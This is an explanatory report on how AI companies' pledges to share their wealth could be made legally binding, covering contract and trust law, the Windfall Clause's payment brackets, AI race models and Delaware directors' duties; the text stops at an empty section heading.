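# The Windfall Clause and other ways to make AI benefit pledges legally binding

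## What makes a promise to share AI's benefits enforceable

Several companies that build advanced AI have promised to share the wealth it creates with people who don't own their stock. These benefit pledges range from a sentence in a list of principles to a stated percentage of a company's shares. Some may prove legally binding, but most are currently statements of intention, and a company that dropped one would face criticism but probably no lawsuit.

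Enforceability matters because the public takes on AI's risks while companies are developing it, and the benefits, if they come, come later. In the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to society" from irresponsibly developed AI and says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away a set share of their profits if those profits become extremely large. The outcome it most seeks to avoid is one in which humanity at large bears the risk and a very small number of actors collect the profits.

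Three pledges from 2026 show how much such promises vary. Writing for OpenAI in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) said everyone should have an opportunity for "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates". Anthropic, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2% "at the board's discretion" for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, said he would give a SpaceX share to "every kid in America" the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) estimated the cost at close to $11 billion.

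Altman and Pachocki's sentence doesn't specify an amount, a date or who has to pay. Anthropic's pledge specifies 5%, but stockholders must approve that amount and the board may decline every further step. Musk gave a number and a year without explaining how the shares would reach the children. That October, Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reported that the companies had yet to settle how their plans would work, how transparent they would be and who would choose the beneficiaries.

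An example helps in comparing the ways a pledge can become a duty. A firm promises a university $100,000 in five equal annual instalments for a fund-raising campaign already under way. It pays $20,000 in each of the first two years and then stops, leaving $60,000 unpaid.

### Contract, and promises that others rely on

A contract needs an acceptance and an offer definite enough to accept. In common-law countries (England, the United States and others whose legal systems descend from England's), it normally also needs consideration, which is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. The university's difficulty is with consideration. If the firm gets nothing for its money, it has promised a gift, and such a promise is ordinarily not binding.

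Judges have often found an exchange even when it was not obvious. In a 1927 New York case, a donor had pledged $5,000 to Allegheny College, paid $1,000, repudiated the rest and died. The college sued her estate and recovered the other $4,000. According to PastPaperHero's *Allegheny Coll. v. Nat'l Chautauqua Cnty. Bank, 246 N.Y. 369 (N.Y. 1927)*, the college took on a duty to maintain a memorial fund in the donor's name when it accepted the $1,000, and that duty was consideration for the whole $5,000. The dissent considered the pledge a gift that the donor was free to revoke. On the majority's view, the university in the example would have a stronger claim if it could show that it took the first $40,000 on the understanding that it would run, say, a scholarship bearing the firm's name.

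Promissory estoppel can make the promise enforceable without an exchange. Under this doctrine, a promise binds if the person making it should have expected others to act on it, they did act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. According to Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, the American contracts scholar Samuel Williston coined the term in a 1920 treatise to describe cases in which courts had enforced what were clearly gifts. In its 1927 opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Grounds II*, the New York court treated promissory estoppel as "the equivalent of consideration" for charitable pledges.

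The standard American wording of the doctrine is in section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that courts often follow but need not. The section makes a promise to donate to a charity binding even without proof that anyone relied on it. One of its illustrations, which O'Keefe and colleagues reprint, closely resembles the university's case. A donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the university's decision to continue its campaign is enough to bind the estate.

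Not every state accepts this shortcut. In California, a charity must show either consideration or that it relied on the pledge to its detriment (Holland & Knight, 2015), and O'Keefe and colleagues note that New York also requires some action or forbearance. Massachusetts has been stricter. In 1989 its highest court refused to enforce an oral pledge to a congregation that had budgeted around the money but spent nothing (PastPaperHero, *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo, 405 Mass. 365, 540 N.E.2d 691 (1989)*). Even the Restatement is unclear about how much reliance should count, as *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) discusses at length. So a university that has hired builders in reliance on the $60,000 is in a much better position than one that has only entered the sum in next year's budget.

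A pledge to everyone is weaker than any of these. No particular person accepted it or gave anything in return, and it would be hard to find someone who relied on it, for example by turning down a job because OpenAI expects prosperity to spread. Some donors expressly rule out a contract. The Giving Pledge, a campaign in which billionaires undertake to give away much of their wealth, describes itself as "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract" (quoted by Holland & Knight). An AI company that wanted its pledge to be binding would need another organisation to take on duties in return, or at least to begin work in reliance on the money.

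### Trusts, charities and company charters

With a trust, an owner transfers property to a trustee, who must hold it for named beneficiaries or for a charitable purpose. If the firm had given the full $100,000 to a bank at the outset, as trustee for the university under a trust the firm could not revoke, its change of mind in the third year would have made no difference, because the money would no longer have been the firm's to withhold. The bank would have owed the university a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest. The drawback for the firm is that it has to part with the money on the first day, since announcing a plan to set up a trust later is just another promise.

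Anthropic has chosen a different form for its fund, which it describes as a wholly owned limited liability company. This leaves it free to move between different kinds of giving. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that a nonprofit foundation would have had to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year and file public tax returns. Ownership also means that whoever controls Anthropic controls the fund, unless the governance terms provide otherwise. Anthropic had not yet published those terms when it announced the plan.

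By law, a charity's managers may spend its assets only on its charitable purpose, the public aim for which it exists. This restriction applies to the $40,000 that the university has already received. Because no private person owns the benefit of a charitable purpose, each US state's attorney general, its chief law officer, supervises charities for the public. These rules mattered when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, restructured in 2025. But they cover only assets a charity already has, so they don't help the university collect the other $60,000 from an ordinary business.

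A business can also write a public aim into its charter, the founding document it files with the state. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's stated benefit, quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

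In practice, such a charter mostly protects directors who want to put the public first. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more freedom to refuse.

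That permits the firm to do good but does not oblige it to pay anyone. The enforcement rights also belong to the wrong people. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that, under company law generally, only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. If the firm in the example had put "support for higher education" in its charter, the university could not have sued to enforce those words. The shareholders might have been able to, but they gain when the firm keeps the $60,000.

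### Statutes and misleading statements

A legislature can impose a duty, most simply through a tax, whether or not anyone has promised anything. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that democratic measures are often more legitimate than private ones and that states have more power to make companies comply. A company also cannot contract its way out of a tax. Their argument for a private commitment is largely practical. One company can sign on its own, whereas they did not expect governments to agree to tax an AI windfall and distribute it globally, and a national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that levied it. They also worry that a legislature that waits until a company has earned the windfall will face a far richer opponent. Even if a statute passes, a later legislature can repeal it.

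Under laws that protect consumers and investors from misleading statements, a case usually depends on whether a statement was false or misleading when the company made it. Breaking a promise does not by itself prove that, since the company may have meant to pay when it made the promise. If the company kept advertising its $100,000 gift after privately deciding to stop paying, a state enforcer might win a penalty or an order to withdraw the advertisements, but the university would still be $60,000 short.

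Vague words make these cases harder to bring. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but Ortutay notes that it was not legally binding. Anthropic's warning to investors that it may not achieve its purpose also makes it harder for them to claim later that the company misled them.

### Who may sue, and what a court can order

Standing is a person's right to bring a particular claim to court. The university has standing because the firm made its promise to the university. A local shopkeeper who expected more trade very probably lacks standing, and so does a student who hoped for a scholarship from the fourth instalment, unless the agreement gave students their own rights. A shareholder of the firm may have standing to ask a court to stop the payments, on the ground that the directors are breaching their fiduciary duties by giving away the company's money.

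If the university sues and wins, the usual remedy is damages, which are meant to put it in the position it would have been in if the pledge had been kept. That means $60,000 plus interest. After one missed payment, though, only $20,000 is overdue unless the pledge agreement makes the whole balance due on default, as a careful agreement will. A university that wins on promissory estoppel may get less, because Section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires". If the university had spent $15,000 on architects because of the pledge, a judge could award only that amount.

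An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, not to do it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a claimant who wants a permanent injunction must win on the merits, show irreparable harm, and persuade the court that the balance of fairness favors it. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that harm is irreparable only when money could not fairly compensate for it. The university fails that test because it has lost a known sum of money.

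Specific performance, an order to do what was promised, faces the same obstacle, because courts generally reserve it for cases in which damages are inadequate. If the pledge was for cash, a judgment for $60,000 gives the university what it was promised, so such an order would add little. But if the firm had promised shares in itself and was not listed on a stock market, nobody could say with confidence what the shares were worth, or would be worth in ten years. The university would then have a serious argument for an order to hand them over, and might also want an injunction to stop the firm from selling them to somebody else in the meantime. Pledges of AI wealth increasingly take the form of shares, so these two orders matter more for them than for ordinary donations.

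### Five questions for every case

The same questions apply to every arrangement, from a line in a mission statement to a signed contract.

1. Who owes what? A company, its founders and its charitable foundation are separate debtors. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported, and even if that pledge were enforceable, it would bind seven people and leave the company owing nothing. The amount matters as much as the debtor. A judge can calculate 5% of a company's shares, but not "a meaningful share" of prosperity.

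2. Who can sue? It may be a counterparty to a contract, a trust's beneficiary, a shareholder, an attorney general, or no one. Having the right is also different from having a reason to use it, as with the shareholders who profit from the breach.

3. What can a court order? The possibilities include paying a sum, transferring shares, halting a transaction and paying a penalty to the state. Only some of these deliver what the company promised.

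4. Who can change the terms? Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, lists "universal prosperity" among OpenAI's principles and undertakes to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, so OpenAI can revise them alone. It has revised such language before: Gioino (2026) reported that the company removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. A contract normally takes both parties to amend, which is a real protection only if the other party is independent and wants the money.

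5. What happens as the company's power grows? O'Keefe and colleagues use annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, as a rough threshold for a windfall. They concede that a company at that level would be among the most powerful agents in the world, able to outspend any opponent in court, hunt for loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. The university can collect its $60,000 because the firm has no realistic way to defy a judgment. Nobody can be sure that this would hold for a company of that size.

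## The Windfall Clause: what a company would have to pay

The Windfall Clause started as a short aside in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom proposed a norm called the common good principle, which begins "Superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity". He thought companies could accept it and still make money. A company could adopt a "windfall clause" under which shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and any profits above that would be divided equally among all people.

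O'Keefe and colleagues turned the aside into a proposal that a company could sign. A submission to the REF, the British assessment of university research, lists their 2020 report as an extension of an economic concept from Bostrom's book. The report kept the threshold but dropped the fixed sum. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe emphasized how large a company's profits are relative to the global economy. The report also dropped the 100% rate above the ceiling, which would have given a company no reason to earn more once it reached that level.

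### Six aims and four brackets

O'Keefe and colleagues listed six aims for the windfall function, the formula that turns a company's yearly profit into the amount it owes. One is transparency: anyone should be able to check easily whether the company has paid, because clear terms prevent disputes and are easier to enforce. Another is scale-sensitivity, which means the amount should depend on the size of the world economy in the year of payment, since a profit that looks extraordinary today may look modest after decades of growth. The function should also be adequate, meaning that the amount is large enough to make a real difference to the problems that prompted the proposal, such as mass unemployment.

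The remaining aims concern how a signatory would behave. A signatory should owe small sums well before it earns a windfall (pre-windfall commitment). Early payments would give the recipients practice while little money was at stake, and a court could treat them as evidence that the company intended its promise to be binding. Earning more should always leave a company better off (incentive alignment), or it might spend pointlessly to hold down its profits. Signing should not put a company at a serious disadvantage against rivals that haven't signed (competitiveness).

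The report sketches four profit brackets to show that one formula could roughly meet all six aims. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of GWP | Share of that slice the company owes |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Profit here means the combined pre-tax income of the company and its subsidiaries, and a body such as the World Bank would supply the figure for GWP. The 1% rate roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the 21% federal tax on American corporate profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits would have reached 1% of GWP, and they could hardly imagine one passing 10%. Even with an unusually high profit margin of 20%, a company with profits of 10% of GWP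 would take in about half of all the revenue in the world.

### What companies would owe

The report's simplest example is a company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product (GWP). It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP (0.009% of GWP), and 20% of profits between 1% and 2% of GWP (0.2% of GWP). The total is 0.209% of GWP, or a little over 10% of the company's profits.

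The other example uses dollars. A company earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, around the time when surveyed researchers expected AI to outperform people at all economically relevant tasks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast a world economy of $268 trillion for that year, with both sums in 2010 dollars. The company then owes:

- nothing on its first $268 billion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
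- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

That makes $488.12 billion for the year, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. About 95% of it comes from the 20% bracket, so the total depends heavily on where that bracket starts.

The brackets are set as shares of GWP, and AI that earned one company $5 trillion would probably enlarge the whole economy. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the OECD forecast may not allow for advanced AI. If the world economy in 2060 were twice as large as forecast, at $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would be only 0.93% of GWP. The company would never reach the 20% bracket, and its payment would fall to about $45 billion. The clause is intended to scale payments to a company's profits relative to the world economy, but this means a company could earn trillions in a booming economy and give away less than 1% of its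 profits.

When the report appeared, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had profits large enough for the second bracket. This was based on 2018 figures, when Aramco's profit was about $111 billion, or 0.129% of the $85.8 trillion world economy. Aramco would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple had the next-highest profit, at $59.5 billion after tax. The clause counts profit before tax, but Apple's pre-tax profit of about $73 billion was also too small for the second bracket.

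The remark no longer holds. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $120 billion of pre-tax profit for 2024, when the world economy produced roughly $111 trillion. That put it just inside the second bracket, so it would have owed less than $100 million. The chipmaker Nvidia made about $84 billion before tax in its financial year to January 2025 and would have owed nothing, as would OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lost money in 2024. Alphabet and Nvidia have grown since, but with a world economy of that size, the 20% rate applies only to annual profit above about $1.1 trillion.

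Other formulas would cover more companies. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a clause based on market value "especially promising", partly because a company can't easily push its own share price down without angering shareholders. It could apply to a loss-making company that investors value highly, though the company might then owe money in a year when it had no profits. The terms could also depend on a company's prospects when it signs, with smaller obligations for companies that are more likely to earn a windfall, because the promise costs them more. The report also considers a cap on investors' returns, like the one OpenAI had already adopted, which limited its first-round investors to one hundred times their money. Companies could also pay in shares.

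### Who would receive the money

The clause needs a distributor, a body that receives the money and, as the other party to the contract, can sue for it. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants to highly cost-effective projects. To prevent corruption, several managers would have to approve each grant, no manager could approve one that mainly benefited their own country, and no country could receive more than a set amount. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The report therefore borrows an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that a charity's founding documents give an outside party, a "contract plaintiff", the right to monitor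 the managers and sue them. A contract plaintiff could police how the fund spent its money, but the fund itself would still be responsible for collecting from the company.

Under the Windfall Trust, every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary. The trustees could pay out money or invest it for later generations, and beneficiaries could hold them to their fiduciary duties. To guard against seizure by a government, the company could pay several trusts in different countries and cut off any that became corrupt. Equal shares would be small, since the $488.12 billion in the example is only about $61 each for eight billion people. O'Keefe and colleagues argue against spending the whole windfall on payments to individuals, citing research by the charity evaluator GiveWell that found malaria prevention and deworming more cost-effective than cash grants.

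A nonprofit has since taken the name Windfall Trust. It began as a group that researched and promoted policies for sharing AI's gains, not as a fund for everyone in the world.

The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. An oversight body would divide the money among teams, called "pods", working in areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure, and would close those that performed badly. Its board might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. The pods would need computing power and AI systems, which the paying company might well sell. Because the public could object to money flowing back to the company, the report suggests letting it donate these services and deduct their value from what it owes, but only when a pod asks for them.

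All three sketches make some concessions to the company, because signing is voluntary. The fund might have to publicise the donor's generosity, the trust might buy the company out, returning money to its investors, and AI companies could help to govern the AI for Good Fund. Each concession makes signing more attractive, but it also gives the distributor a reason to stay on good terms with a company it may have to sue.

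### When companies would join

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the clause costs a company little now, because a windfall is unlikely, and may bring early benefits. A signatory might earn public goodwill, attract researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and face less pressure for hostile regulation. In a study cited in the report, companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. It is unclear whether a promise about distant profits would have a similar effect.

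In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found a different reason to join, which is that the clause might make a race between AI companies less dangerous. They started from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In this model, each company has a capability, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

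How hard the companies race depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a company is as happy with a rival's victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster. When all the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If winning safely is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0, the winner's expected payoff is 0.4 and the loser's is 0.2.

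Now suppose the winner has to give half the prize to good causes, and every company considers those donations only 20% as bad as disaster. Losing is then less bad, because half of the prize goes to something the loser mostly likes. That reduces effective enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28 and raises the winner's safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The expected payoff is about 0.65 for the winner and 0.47 for the loser, so both gain even though the winner gives half the prize away. A pledge of about 65% would remove the risk of disaster and raise the winner's expected payoff to 0.87.

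Bova and colleagues find that companies often do better by joining the clause, even if they pledge the entire windfall. In their standard case, with two companies and a 23% risk of disaster without a clause, joining is better as long as the companies consider the donations no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. They also find that companies are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer together. With enough competitors, a company would join even if it would rather see a rival win than have its own winnings go to the chosen causes.

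The third finding is that companies rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. The leader might prefer a weaker clause, but would rather keep the existing one than have none. This assumes that the leader would otherwise have cut corners on safety. In the model, a leader can also be so far ahead that it can be fully safe without the clause. For that company, the clause only costs money, unless it values the donations as highly as its own profits. In the standard two-company case, where each company's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the lead is that large about 56% of the time. So the company most likely to owe the money would often have a reason to want to leave.

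The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor has joined, which stops anyone from gaining by staying out but gives each company a veto. It further assumes that a windfall always carries some risk of disaster, and that a disaster hurts every company equally. A company that became rich from a safe product would have no such reason to sign. The model also doesn't cover whether a winner would pay once the race was over. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this problem and respond that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit.

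On this model, the illustrative clause's pledge is also too small to make a race much safer. Under the 2020 brackets, a company with profits at 2% of GWP gives away about 10% of them, and even at 10% of GWP it gives away only about 18%. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a 10% pledge raises the winner's safety from 0.40 to just 0.44. The clause could still raise a great deal of money for charity.

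### Who controls the donations

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay from early 2023, argues instead that the clause could intensify racing. Its author expects the chief executive to decide in practice where the money goes. In a reader's summary that the author accepted, a chief executive who owns 10% of a company normally has 10% of its profits to spend. Under a clause that takes half the profits, the same person has 5% to spend privately and directs another 50% to philanthropy, which someone with strong political interests might well prefer.

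Rival executives would then have more to fear from losing. Much of the winner's profit would normally go to a broad group of shareholders, which may include the rivals themselves, whereas under a clause a competitor whose politics they dislike could spend trillions of dollars on its favourite causes. The 2021 model assumes that all companies feel the same way about the donations, which would not be true in this case. If only the winner likes the causes, the clause does little to make losing more acceptable to the others and may make them race harder.

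A commenter replied that all three distributors in the 2020 report are separate from the company. The author conceded that the criticism was really about how attempts to implement the clause would work in practice, but answered that management would still have enormous discretion over how to set up any trust. Oversight by the company's board would help only a little, because many technology start-ups have weak boards and founders with extra votes. Letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings would reduce the incentive to race, but for shareholders who already give to charity, it might amount to having no clause.

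The essay proposes that every company name the same beneficiaries in advance, such as the United Nations, the American government, or everyone in the world through equal cash payments. That would answer most of the objection, and the Windfall Trust already comes close to doing this. It would also remove one of the inducements in the 2020 report, which suggests giving companies "some influence over how the windfall is spent". The essay's argument becomes stronger as companies get more of that influence.

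Even a well-designed clause might deter investors. A company that had not signed could offer them a larger share of any windfall, so they might put their money into less public-spirited competitors. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. Their best answer is to pay the distributor in shares and let new investors rank ahead of it. They write that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives. The all-or-nothing trigger in the 2021 model would also avoid this disadvantage in raising money, but one company's refusal would release all the others.

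### The clause beside a tax

A company with a windfall would pay something close to a second corporate tax. A legislature could raise similar sums by adding top brackets to an existing tax. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests, as an illustration, an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP. As with any national tax, most of the benefit would stay in the country that levied it, but O'Keefe and colleagues think the money could do more good abroad.

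Payments under the clause and corporate taxes could also add up to more than a company's profits. The 2020 definition counts profit before tax, and American law limits a corporation's deduction for charitable gifts to 10% of its taxable income. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* notes that the combined bill could exceed 100% of profits if a government responded to advanced AI with very high corporate taxes. In the clause's top bracket, a company would lose money on each extra dollar of profit if the tax rate were above 50% and it could not deduct its payments. Counting profit after tax would solve this.

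O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to let an appropriate tax replace the obligation, such as a well-designed global tax but not a poorly designed national one. They suggest that an independent international body could decide which taxes qualify. A shorter version of the proposal mentions relieving a company once its combined burden passes a reasonable threshold. Either rule protects signatories from paying twice, but a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would have every reason to argue that the rule releases it from the obligation.

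### Whether anyone has signed

No AI company has announced signing a Windfall Clause. The essay on racing reported in 2023 that its author knew of no company that had backed such a commitment with a legally binding trust. None of the 2026 pledges by OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk ties a payment to a company's profits as a share of GWP, as the clause's formula does.

Some contracts between American local governments and sports teams include smaller windfall clauses. When a local government helps pay for a private arena, the contract sometimes gives the public a share of the proceeds if the owners later sell the team for a windfall. The government can offer a subsidy in return for that promise, whereas the 2020 proposal relies mainly on goodwill and on the small chance that a company will ever have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that once a company has a clear prospect of windfall profits,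 the promise becomes expensive and the company is less likely to make it.

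## Whether directors may sign: the clause under Delaware company law

A company can sign a Windfall Clause only if its directors agree, and a shareholder might object that directors have no right to promise so much of the company's money to outsiders. O'Keefe and colleagues considered this objection mainly under Delaware law and concluded that directors may sign, largely because the promise costs so little when they make it. That low cost was a fair assumption for almost any company in 2020, but it is much harder to assume for a leading AI company in 2026.

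### Why directors may give money away

Section 122(9) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives every Delaware corporation the power to donate "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they use this power, so they may give money away only if they believe the gift serves the corporation.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts rarely second-guess that belief if the directors had no personal interest in the decision, informed themselves and acted in good faith. The benefit to the company can be intangible or uncertain. A board can give to a local hospital in the hope of earning goodwill, without having to prove what the goodwill is worth. O'Keefe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the clause.

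A manager who worked for the charity receiving the money would probably lose this protection. But sitting on the charity's board does not count as a personal benefit, and Delaware judges have tolerated gifts to managers' "pet charities". A chief executive is therefore largely free to favour a distributor he likes, which was the worry in the 2023 essay on racing.

Delaware courts also require gifts to be "reasonable", and they use the 10% limit on the federal tax deduction for corporate gifts as a "helpful guide". O'Keefe and colleagues found only one Delaware case on how far above that limit a company may go. In *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, was asked to approve the settlement of a shareholder suit. The settlement included the company's donation to a museum for its chief executive's art collection. One side put the gift at 7% of the company's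 net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court did not choose between the figures, but it found the gift "within the range of reasonableness", and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed on appeal.

The judge approved a settlement and did not rule on a fully contested gift, so the case is weak evidence that 17% is acceptable. It is better evidence that Delaware's judges are reluctant to police corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues found a handful of modern challenges to company gifts, and no American court had struck down the gift in any of them.

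Payments under the illustrative clause come close to the tax guide. In the example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 pays $488.12 billion, or 9.8% of its profits. The share passes 10% once profits reach about 1.9% of gross world product, and 17% at about 6.4%. These comparisons are rough, because taxable income, net income and the clause's pre-tax profit are different measures. Still, a company with a moderate windfall could argue that its payment was reasonable even by the standards of the year it paid.

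### Judging the promise on the day of signing

A company with a larger windfall would need another argument. O'Keefe and colleagues say a court should look at the clause's expected cost when the directors signed, which is the possible payments multiplied by their probability and discounted because they lie in the future. The business judgment rule exists partly to protect directors from hindsight, since a judge who knows a decision turned out badly may too easily conclude it was careless.

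*The Windfall Clause* cites a 2007 Delaware case involving Tyson Foods, which had promised benefits to a consultant's wife. The court said the relevant figure would be the cost of the risk the company accepted when it made the contract, not what it ended up paying after the consultant died.

Stock options are a more dramatic example. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. Zuckerberg used the options in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares, for a pre-tax gain of more than $5.3 billion. That would be an absurd amount to pay someone for running a $100 million company, but the grant is judged by what it was worth in 2005. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should likewise judge a Windfall Clause by its expected cost when the company signs it.

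The analogy with stock options works for timing but helps less in judging whether the price was right. Options are an ordinary form of pay, so a board can compare its grant with those of similar companies. A board has no signed Windfall Clause to use as a comparison, so it would have to estimate the cost itself.

### From $649 million to $207 billion

O'Keefe and colleagues made such an estimate for a company in 2019. They gave it a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, which they considered optimistic, and assumed for simplicity that it would then owe $488.12 billion a year for ever. They discounted the payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies, which gave a present value of $64.93 billion. Multiplying by the 1% chance gave an expected cost of $649.34 million. All sums are in 2010 dollars.

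For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor in America in 2015, gave about $414 million that year. On these figures, the clause would cost about 60% more than that.

The estimate discounts payments incorrectly. It multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, but a 10% discount rate means dividing by 1.1. If money earns 10%, $100 today becomes $110 in a year, so $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. Multiplying by 0.9 would make it worth $99. The gap is small after one year, but a dollar due in 41 years is worth 1.3 cents by the estimate's method and 2.0 cents by the standard one.

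At a 10% discount rate, yearly payments that start immediately and never end are worth eleven times one payment, so payments of $488.12 billion are worth about $5.37 trillion. Discounting that over the 41-year delay leaves $107.9 billion, and 1% of that is $1.08 billion. The correction raises the cost by about two-thirds, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because a large technology company could spend that much on its reputation without much trouble from shareholders.

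The result depends far more on the chance of a windfall and on when it starts. Suppose a leading AI company in 2026 has a 10% chance of a windfall, with payments beginning in ten years and the yearly amount unchanged. Discounting the same $5.37 trillion at 10% a year for ten years gives $2.07 trillion, and multiplying that by the 10% chance gives $207 billion.

| Chance of a windfall | Years until first payment | Method | Expected cost at signing |
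|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | Multiply by 0.9 a year | $649 million |
| 1% | 41 | Divide by 1.1 a year | $1.08 billion |
| 1% | 10 | Divide by 1.1 a year | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | 10 | Divide by 1.1 a year | $207 billion |

Nobody knows whether 10% and ten years are right for any particular company, but the cost stays high under more cautious assumptions. With a discount rate of 20%, for example, it would still be about $47 billion. Holding the yearly payment at $488.12 billion may also understate what the signatory would owe. A company earning $5 trillion will owe more if the world economy in ten years is smaller than the example assumes for 2060.

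### Does the argument still work in 2026?

Directors can't defend signing as low-cost when the expected cost is $207 billion, about 500 times Gilead's gift. It is slightly fairer to compare Gilead's donations for a single year with an annual payment, but $207 billion is equivalent to paying $20.7 billion every year from next year, which is still 50 times what Gilead gave. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this problem by saying that signing would not be a breach of duty "unless windfall profits were imminent", but they don't say how near counts as imminent. Directors would have the hardest time justifying a signature at the companies where it would be worth most.

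Directors would have a better defence if they compared the clause's cost with the profits that would fund it. On the assumptions that produce the $207 billion cost, the company's possible windfall profits are worth about $2.1 trillion today, before tax, and the clause takes 9.8% of that. The percentage would be the same if the chance of a windfall were 1% or 50%, because a higher chance raises the clause's cost and the value of the profits in the same proportion. Directors could therefore argue that they had promised a reasonable proportion, within the 10% guide, of profits that the shareholders might never receive.

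This extends the Delaware cases, and a court might not accept it. The tax guide concerns gifts out of a year's income, and the gift in *Sullivan* was for a single museum. A company that signs in 2026 may have no taxable income and would be committing its profits indefinitely. If profits rose well beyond the example, the proportion given away would also rise, to about 18% when profits equal 10% of gross world product and higher above that.

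The directors would also need to explain what the company gets in return. Goodwill and easier recruitment might be worth $1 billion, but they are unlikely to be worth $207 billion. A more promising answer is that signing might reduce the company's political risk. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that governments would probably not let a company keep its whole windfall, especially if AI had put many people out of work. They might tax it heavily or seize its assets. Suppose the board believes there is a 30% chance that the company will lose half its windfall this way, and that signing would cut the chance to 10%. That reduction would be worth about $212 billion to the company, slightly more than the clause costs.

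The percentages are invented, and a real board would struggle to support them with evidence. But the business judgment rule doesn't require the board to be right. If independent directors took advice, considered such estimates and rationally concluded that the clause was good for the company, they would have a respectable defence. An ordinary Delaware corporation could probably still sign in 2026, though with more legal risk than O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, and only after much more work by its board.

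### Public benefit status and the charter

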